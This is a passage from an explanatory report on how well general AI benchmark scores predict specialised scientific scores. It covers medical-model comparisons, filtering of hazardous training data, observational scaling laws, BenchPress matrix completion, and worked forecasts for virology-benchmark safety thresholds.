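On questions about doctors' notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better than its general counterpart in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. When the researchers also trained both models in each pair on the practice questions for each test, the medical models did better on questions of medical knowledge by only 1.6% on average, and had no consistent advantage on questions about doctors' notes. The first version of the study, *Medical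 Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), also found that nearly all the medical language models failed to improve consistently on their general counterparts.

These results could mean that medical scores depend mostly on general ability. Jeong and colleagues also mention that Llama 3 8B, a general model, did better on a public medical leaderboard than an older medical model with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times its size. Improving the general model may therefore raise medical scores more than adding medical training.

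However, the general models had probably learnt a lot of medicine already. Their developers didn't disclose the training data in detail, and Jeong and colleagues point out that it may have included the same articles used for the medical training. If it did, a small difference in scores between the general and medical models would be weak evidence about whether medical training helps.

The contrast with ether0 fits this explanation. Its base model had probably had little training in writing down new molecules, and even DeepSeek-R1 failed at most of the tasks, so there was a lot left to learn. ether0 was also trained on the tasks themselves, with a reward for correct answers, whereas training on PubMed articles teaches a model to predict medical text. Additional training is more likely to move a specialised score away from what the general score would predict if it teaches something that ordinary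 training leaves out.

### Deliberate separation and ordinary practice

The experiments with filtering and ether0 are hard to reconcile with the extreme form of Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability determines every score. They are compatible with the milder form, where only the skill of using facts is general. They also don't contradict the correlations that Ren and colleagues found, because general and specialised scores can rise together when developers train models in every subject, even if they would be easy to separate.

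The correlation can also be high when the general score is badly misleading for one model. Suppose 26 models rank in the same order on a general test and in virology, and the developer of the third-best model then filters out virology so thoroughly that the model drops to last place in virology. The rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.81, which most researchers would still call strong.

Such exceptions may become more common for hazardous topics. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None has said precisely what it removed or how well the filter worked. If some developers filter thoroughly and others don't, the correlation between general capability and WMDP scores should be weaker among newer models than among those Ren and colleagues tested in 2024. Developers have no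 similar reason to remove knowledge of solubility or crystal structures, so correlations for harmless fields could stay high.

### Whether knowledge separates more easily than procedure

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge might be especially easy to remove because precise scientific facts come from a small share of a model's training documents, which a developer can find and leave out. They contrast facts with general tendencies, such as producing insulting text, which do not depend on precise information and which filtering does not reliably prevent. Troubleshooting an experiment may fall between the two, since it requires facts about the experiment, but a model can learn from texts about car repair or software how to reason from a symptom back to a cause.

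This suggests that procedure tasks should be harder to separate from general capability than knowledge tasks, but that depends on which facts the procedure tasks need. In an invented example, a filter reduces the share of hazardous facts a model knows from 80% to 40% and leaves the share of ordinary facts at 80%. The model reasons correctly 90% of the time and answers a question correctly only if it knows every required fact and reasons without error.

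| Type of question | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| One hazardous fact, no reasoning | 80% | 40% |
| Two ordinary facts and reasoning | 58% | 58% |
| Two hazardous facts and reasoning | 58% | 14% |

The procedure question that needs only ordinary facts is unaffected. The one that needs two hazardous facts loses three quarters of its score, more than the knowledge question does, because missing either fact makes the answer wrong. Real filters are less selective than this one. The filter used by O'Brien and colleagues also removed documents about common enzymes, so it may have reduced the model's knowledge of routine laboratory work. They did not test this, because WMDP measures factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out or correct an experiment.

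Scientific training made the most difference to ether0 on tasks closest to procedures, such as planning a reaction or redesigning a molecule. These tasks resemble a chemist's work more than recalling a fact does, and ether0 outperformed every general model on them, but it had no lead over o1 on multiple-choice questions about things like a molecule's smell or toxicity, which are closer to knowledge tasks. Narayanan and colleagues think the amount of practice may explain the difference, since the training set had more than 600,000 open-answer problems and only about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Many open-answer problems also have more than one correct answer, so the model could try different solutions instead of memorising one.

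## Predicting specialised scores from general ones

Forecasts from general scores are least accurate for filtered models and for specialists such as ether0. Most models are neither filtered nor specialised, and for them the size of the typical forecast error, in points, matters.

### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers usually find one by training a series of models of increasing size, which few other researchers can afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing models instead. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, arithmetic word problems, programming exercises and tests of common sense.

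They first reduced the eight scores to three principal components, which captured about 97% of the variation between models (the first alone captured nearly 80%). They then checked how the components relate to training computation. Within a family, the first component followed the logarithm of computation almost in a straight line, with an R squared above 0.9, but some families gained more capability than others from the same computation. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve from the components to the score they wanted to predict. In its simplest form, it is

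predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components. The fitting procedure estimates a and the three b's from models that already have scores on the target test. This last step doesn't use the amount of training computation, so it also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers keep that amount secret.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. On tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the errors were much smaller than when they predicted from computation alone. On each of two benchmarks for agents, they also left the top 10% of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, out of the fitting. The predictions were close to these models' scores, although the models used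 for fitting trailed them by more than 10%. In May 2024 they published forecasts for models that did not yet exist, and in September they reported that the forecasts had held up well on 20 newer models.

Predicting strong models' scores from weak models' scores is a harder test than filling in randomly missing scores, and closer to what an evaluator needs. But none of the targets was a specialised scientific benchmark. Some inputs were also closely related to the target. The programming test had a large weight in the forecasts of agent performance, so part of their success came from predicting one kind of programming from another. To avoid this overlap when the target was arithmetic, Ruan and colleagues removed the arithmetic word problems from the inputs.

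A successor, *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025), also uses a few hidden skills to predict scores on several benchmarks across model families.

### How BenchPress fills the gaps

Observational scaling laws need a set of benchmarks with scores for nearly every model. Frontier models have no such set, because each developer reports a different selection of benchmarks. BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, uses whatever scores are available for a model. Their table, from May 2026, covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but its 2,604 scores fill only 23.3% of the cells. They started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. Such a filter tends to exclude new and narrow benchmarks.

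BenchPress describes the table with two factors because two gave the best predictions of known scores that had been hidden. The error rose with more factors. In a second test, the 17 newest models were removed from the fitting data so that the method could not copy a score from a close relative released at about the same time. Two factors still did best on the scale that BenchPress uses.

The other evidence for two factors is weaker. In blocks of the table with no gaps, two components explained between 91% and 98% of the variation. But the block with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks and only six models. Data from six models has at most five components after each benchmark's average is subtracted, so the top two would explain at least 40% of the variation even in random numbers.

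All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on the first factor, so it resembles the general factor in earlier studies. The second factor separates long-document and coding tests from competition mathematics and web-search tests.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to ln(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It then standardises each benchmark, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above that benchmark's average. The prediction, on this standardised scale, is

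μ + (model average − μ) + (benchmark average − μ) + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

The first term, μ, is the average of all the known scores. The next two adjust for how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The last term corrects for the particular pairing of model and benchmark, where u₁ and u₂ describe the model and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. The fitting procedure holds the model values fixed while it solves for the benchmark values, then does the reverse, and repeats this many times. A small penalty on large values reduces the fitting of noise.

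Standardising sets μ and every benchmark average to zero, so the prediction is the model's average plus the correction. BenchPress therefore uses three numbers per model, an average and two factors, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that two numbers largely determine the scores.

In an invented example, a benchmark has an average of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, equivalent to a score of 60%, and a standard deviation of 0.8. A model is on average one standard deviation above the others. With u = (0.5, −1.0) and v = (0.2, 0.4), the correction is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which lowers the standardised prediction from 1 to 0.7. On the logarithmic scale that is 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.96, or a score of 72%. Without the correction, the prediction would be 77%.

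### Comparison with simpler methods

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the error by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from everything else. They tried most methods on several transformations of the scores, and the table gives one version of each method.

| Method | Basis of the prediction | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | Other models' scores on the same benchmark | 10.0 |
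| Model average | The model's average standing on its other tests | 8.2 |
| Similar benchmarks | The model's scores on the ten most correlated benchmarks | 6.3 |
| Observational scaling laws | The eight most widely reported benchmarks | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5, names hidden | Scores of the five most similar models | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | All known scores | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, names shown | The same five models, plus whatever GPT-5.5 knows | 3.5 |

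The model average comes closest to predicting from general capability alone, and its error of 8.2 points is only modestly better than that of a prediction that ignores the model. But a plain average underrates models whose tests were taken mostly by strong models. The ECI corrects for this and would probably have predicted better, so the gap between 8.2 and 4.6 overstates how much knowing a model's particular strengths and weaknesses improves on knowing its general level.

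GPT-5.5 did best when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, but it may have remembered some of the published scores. Observational scaling laws are at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers had to fill gaps even in the eight most widely reported benchmarks before they could apply the method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider this method the better choice when a model is stronger than any in the table.

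None of the methods predicts from release date alone, although the published data include release dates.

BenchPress also predicted scores better than guessing each benchmark's median score on two other collections. Its median error was 2.9 points against 4.1 on HELM, and 2.9 against 7.0 on a larger collection called Every Eval Ever. More elaborate methods may not do much better. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network to fill gaps in tables of any kind. It predicted benchmark scores better than a standard regression method on two collections, one of them an earlier BenchPress table, and worse on two others.

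### What a median error of 4.6 points hides

Some predictions miss by much more than the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated that an interval around each prediction would have to be about 27 points wide, or 13.5 on either side, to contain the true score 90% of the time.

A 27-point interval would often be too wide to answer a question about hazards. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, a prediction of 35% would have an interval of about 21% to 49%. The model might do no better than the average expert (22.1%), or it might score higher than o3 (43.8%).

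Researchers can often tell beforehand which predictions are more reliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second, small model to estimate the likely error of a prediction from how much different prediction methods disagree and how many related scores the table contains. The median error was 1.8 points among the fifth of predictions that this model rated most reliable.

The scores come from company announcements, technical reports and independent leaderboards, which may run the same test in different ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software can move a score by more than five points, and that repeated runs can differ by one to three. Part of the 4.6 points may therefore be disagreement between sources, which no method could predict. If developers report their own models' scores generously, the predictions will also be too high. It is unclear how many scores this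 affects, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the share that comes from a model's own developer as roughly half in one place and about four in five in another.

The hidden scores were also ones that somebody had chosen to publish. If companies tend to leave out tests where a model did unexpectedly badly, predictions could be less accurate for unpublished scores than for published ones.

### Newly released models

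Predicting a new model's scores is harder than filling gaps in a table of existing models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore took 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November, and predicted each one's scores using only earlier models and one, five or ten of its own scores, chosen at random. The median error across the 27 models was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

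These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with no error. The overstatement is largest for models with few scores.

| Model | Scores in the table | Error, 1 revealed | Error, 5 revealed | Error, 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
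| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. With ten revealed, the list of errors contains ten zeros and eleven real errors. The median of 21 numbers is the eleventh smallest, so the reported 0.5 is the smallest real error in a typical trial.

The zeros matter less for models with many scores. Nine of the 27 models have at least 43 scores, and their median errors are 5.3 points with five scores revealed and 4.2 with ten. So the result for five known scores is only slightly too favourable, but most of the apparent improvement from five to ten comes from how errors are counted. An error of 5.3 points is still respectable for a model new to the method.

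### Science scores among the inputs

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict all the others, and found GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and a rating from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Given these five scores, the median error was 3.93 points, though that figure again includes the known scores as perfect predictions. They chose the five using the same table on which they measured the error, so the figure does not estimate how well these benchmarks would work on new models.

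GPQA Diamond consists entirely of science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro contain many. Only ARC-AGI-1 is a general reasoning test. If these benchmarks predict a chemistry score well, that is partly because they include chemistry questions. A cheaper set of five benchmarks has a median error of 4.55. It replaces Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-1 and Codeforces with mathematics and programming tests, but keeps GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

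GPQA Diamond was the first benchmark chosen in every version of the search. Using that score alone, BenchPress correctly ordered 79% of model pairs on other benchmarks, counting only pairs whose scores differed by at least five points. With the ten best inputs, it correctly ordered 89%. GPQA Diamond's predictive value is consistent with its high loading on the general factor.

One experiment comes close to separating general ability from knowledge of the field. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the benchmarks in the same category as the target, such as the other mathematics tests when the target was mathematics, and found no significant change in the prediction error. For science, this removes very little, because their science category contains only GPQA Diamond, the full GPQA set, SuperGPQA (a similar but much larger test) and CritPt (physics research problems). Humanity's Last Exam and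 MMLU-Pro are in other categories, so they would remain as inputs.

A more serious limitation is that none of the 133 benchmarks covers virology, laboratory protocols or molecular geometry. HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, is probably the closest to a specialised biological test, but it is one of the five benchmarks with the weakest links to any other. Its best single predictor, a test of tracing connections through a long description of a network, correlates with it negatively (−0.79). The negative correlation is more plausibly due to the small number of models tested on both than to models getting worse at medicine as they get better at tracing connections.

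The 4.6-point error therefore applies to widely reported benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. It could be larger for a specialised scientific benchmark, but BenchPress has not yet measured this.

### Conditions that make predictions fail

Prediction errors were about 40 times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons why errors vary between models and between benchmarks, and eight were clearly associated with the error.

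Benchmarks were harder to predict when scores on them varied widely, when few models had taken them or when no other benchmark correlated with them at 0.85 or more. Models were harder to predict when they had low scores, did not reason at length before answering, had taken few tests or had no close counterpart in the table. Predictions for new models were worse when the table contained only much older ones. Model size made no detectable difference, but only 25 models had published sizes.

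A new specialised benchmark is likely to meet several of these conditions at once. In its first week, no model has been tested on it, so there are no scores from which to make a prediction. To see how quickly predictions improve as scores come in, the researchers took 23 well-covered benchmarks and treated each as if only a few models had been tested on it.

| Models with known scores on the benchmark | Median error (points) | Width of 80% interval (points) |
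|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten models. Beyond that, extra scores hardly narrow the interval, which suggests that the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between models and from noise in the data. The intervals would probably be wider at every stage for an unusual benchmark, because these 23 are popular tests that resemble many others.

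With so few models, two benchmarks can also correlate closely by chance. In the table, a benchmark of professional work and one of web search correlate at 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. All five are frontier models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that almost any two benchmarks will correlate when the models vary so little.

### A worked forecast

An evaluator who has only a model's ECI can make a simpler forecast with the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to each benchmark. Suppose a virology benchmark has a slope of 0.15 per index point and models at 150 score 50% on average. A model at 164 is 14 points above that, so its predicted score is

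1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × 14)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.1)) = 89%

Real models don't fall exactly on the curve. A model's residual can be expressed in index points, as the difference between its general capability and the capability its virology score would suggest. Epoch AI does something similar in its indices for particular fields. In one of its examples, a model with a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160, so its residual is 5. This is a sizeable difference, because when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as METR measures it.

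| Index of the model | Predicted score | Score if the residual is −5 | Score if the residual is +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 11% | 5% | 21% |
| 150 | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| 164 | 89% | 79% | 95% |

The same residual of 5 points in either direction produces a range of 15 or 16 percentage points at the ends of the curve and 36 in the middle. Forecasts are therefore most precise for models that are almost certain to fail or succeed, where they are least needed.

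### General scores as an early warning

The curve can help an evaluator decide when to run an expensive test. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on the virology benchmark. A typical model reaches 60% at an index of 152.7. If residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 index points, a model at 150 has a predicted score of 50% but about a 29% chance of scoring above 60%.

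To keep that chance below 5%, the evaluator would have to start testing at an index of about 144.5, where the predicted score is only 30%. An evaluator who waited until the predicted score reached 60% would miss the threshold about half the time. The margin depends on the spread of the residuals, which the evaluator has to estimate from models that have taken both kinds of test. If there are few such models, it would be sensible to start earlier still.

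General scores can also show that an unexpectedly high or low result needs checking. If the model at 150 scored 85%, it would be 11.6 index points above expectation, which should happen for only about one model in a hundred. Contamination or heavy training on virology could explain it. If a model at 164 scored 50%, it would be 14 points below expectation, and the evaluator should look for refusals, filtered training data or a technical fault.

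This check shows whether a score is unusual, not whether a model is dangerous. A model with a general score of 164 that scores 89% on the specialised benchmark matches the curve's prediction exactly, but it may still be able to help someone misuse a virus. Comparing a release with similarly capable models, as the Code World Model report does, can establish that the release adds little to what is already available, but not that the capability is safe.

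### Predictions in place of tests

Skipping some tests is easiest to justify during development. Developers repeatedly run the same benchmarks on unfinished versions of a model, which takes time and money, and an error of a few points may not change what they do next. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress ordered 92% of pairs of models correctly when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. A customer comparing models for ordinary work could also save effort by testing only those predicted to do well. For a well-known benchmark that resembles many others, a prediction may be about as close to the published score as a second run with different software.

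The argument is much weaker for new kinds of task. Predicting a score means assuming that the new test relates to general capability in the same way as the tests already in the table. The lower scores on ABC-Bench's undocumented task gave some reason to doubt this assumption. Evaluators can only check it for a new task by giving the task to several models, and by then they have done most of the work of building the benchmark.

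Specialist models' scores are also hard to predict from general ones. One example in Ruan and colleagues' data is CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with additional training on program code. That training lowered its MMLU score from 44% to 31% and raised its score on programming exercises from 13% to 34%. Someone who saw only the MMLU scores would have concluded that the model had become worse at programming. Ruan and colleagues' components can account for such a model because their inputs include a programming test. An evaluator whose inputs include no virology test could make the same mistake with a model specialised in virology.

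Safety thresholds raise a further problem, because underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. A forecast that is too high leads a developer to run an unnecessary test, while one that is too low may lead it to release a hazardous model without safeguards. Choosing a method for its low *median* error gives no extra weight to underestimates. Whoever sets a threshold needs to know how often the method badly underestimates models in the relevant field, and nobody appears to have published that figure for specialised biology. Measured scores are imperfect guides too, as the trial with novices suggested, but predicting them adds further uncertainty.

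Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not argue that benchmarks with predictable scores are unnecessary. Running a test can show which questions a model fails and whether it may have seen them before, which a predicted total cannot. Predictions also depend on real results from recent models. If evaluators stopped running a virology test because its scores had become predictable, the curve used to predict them would soon describe only old models, and the evaluators could not tell when it became inaccurate.
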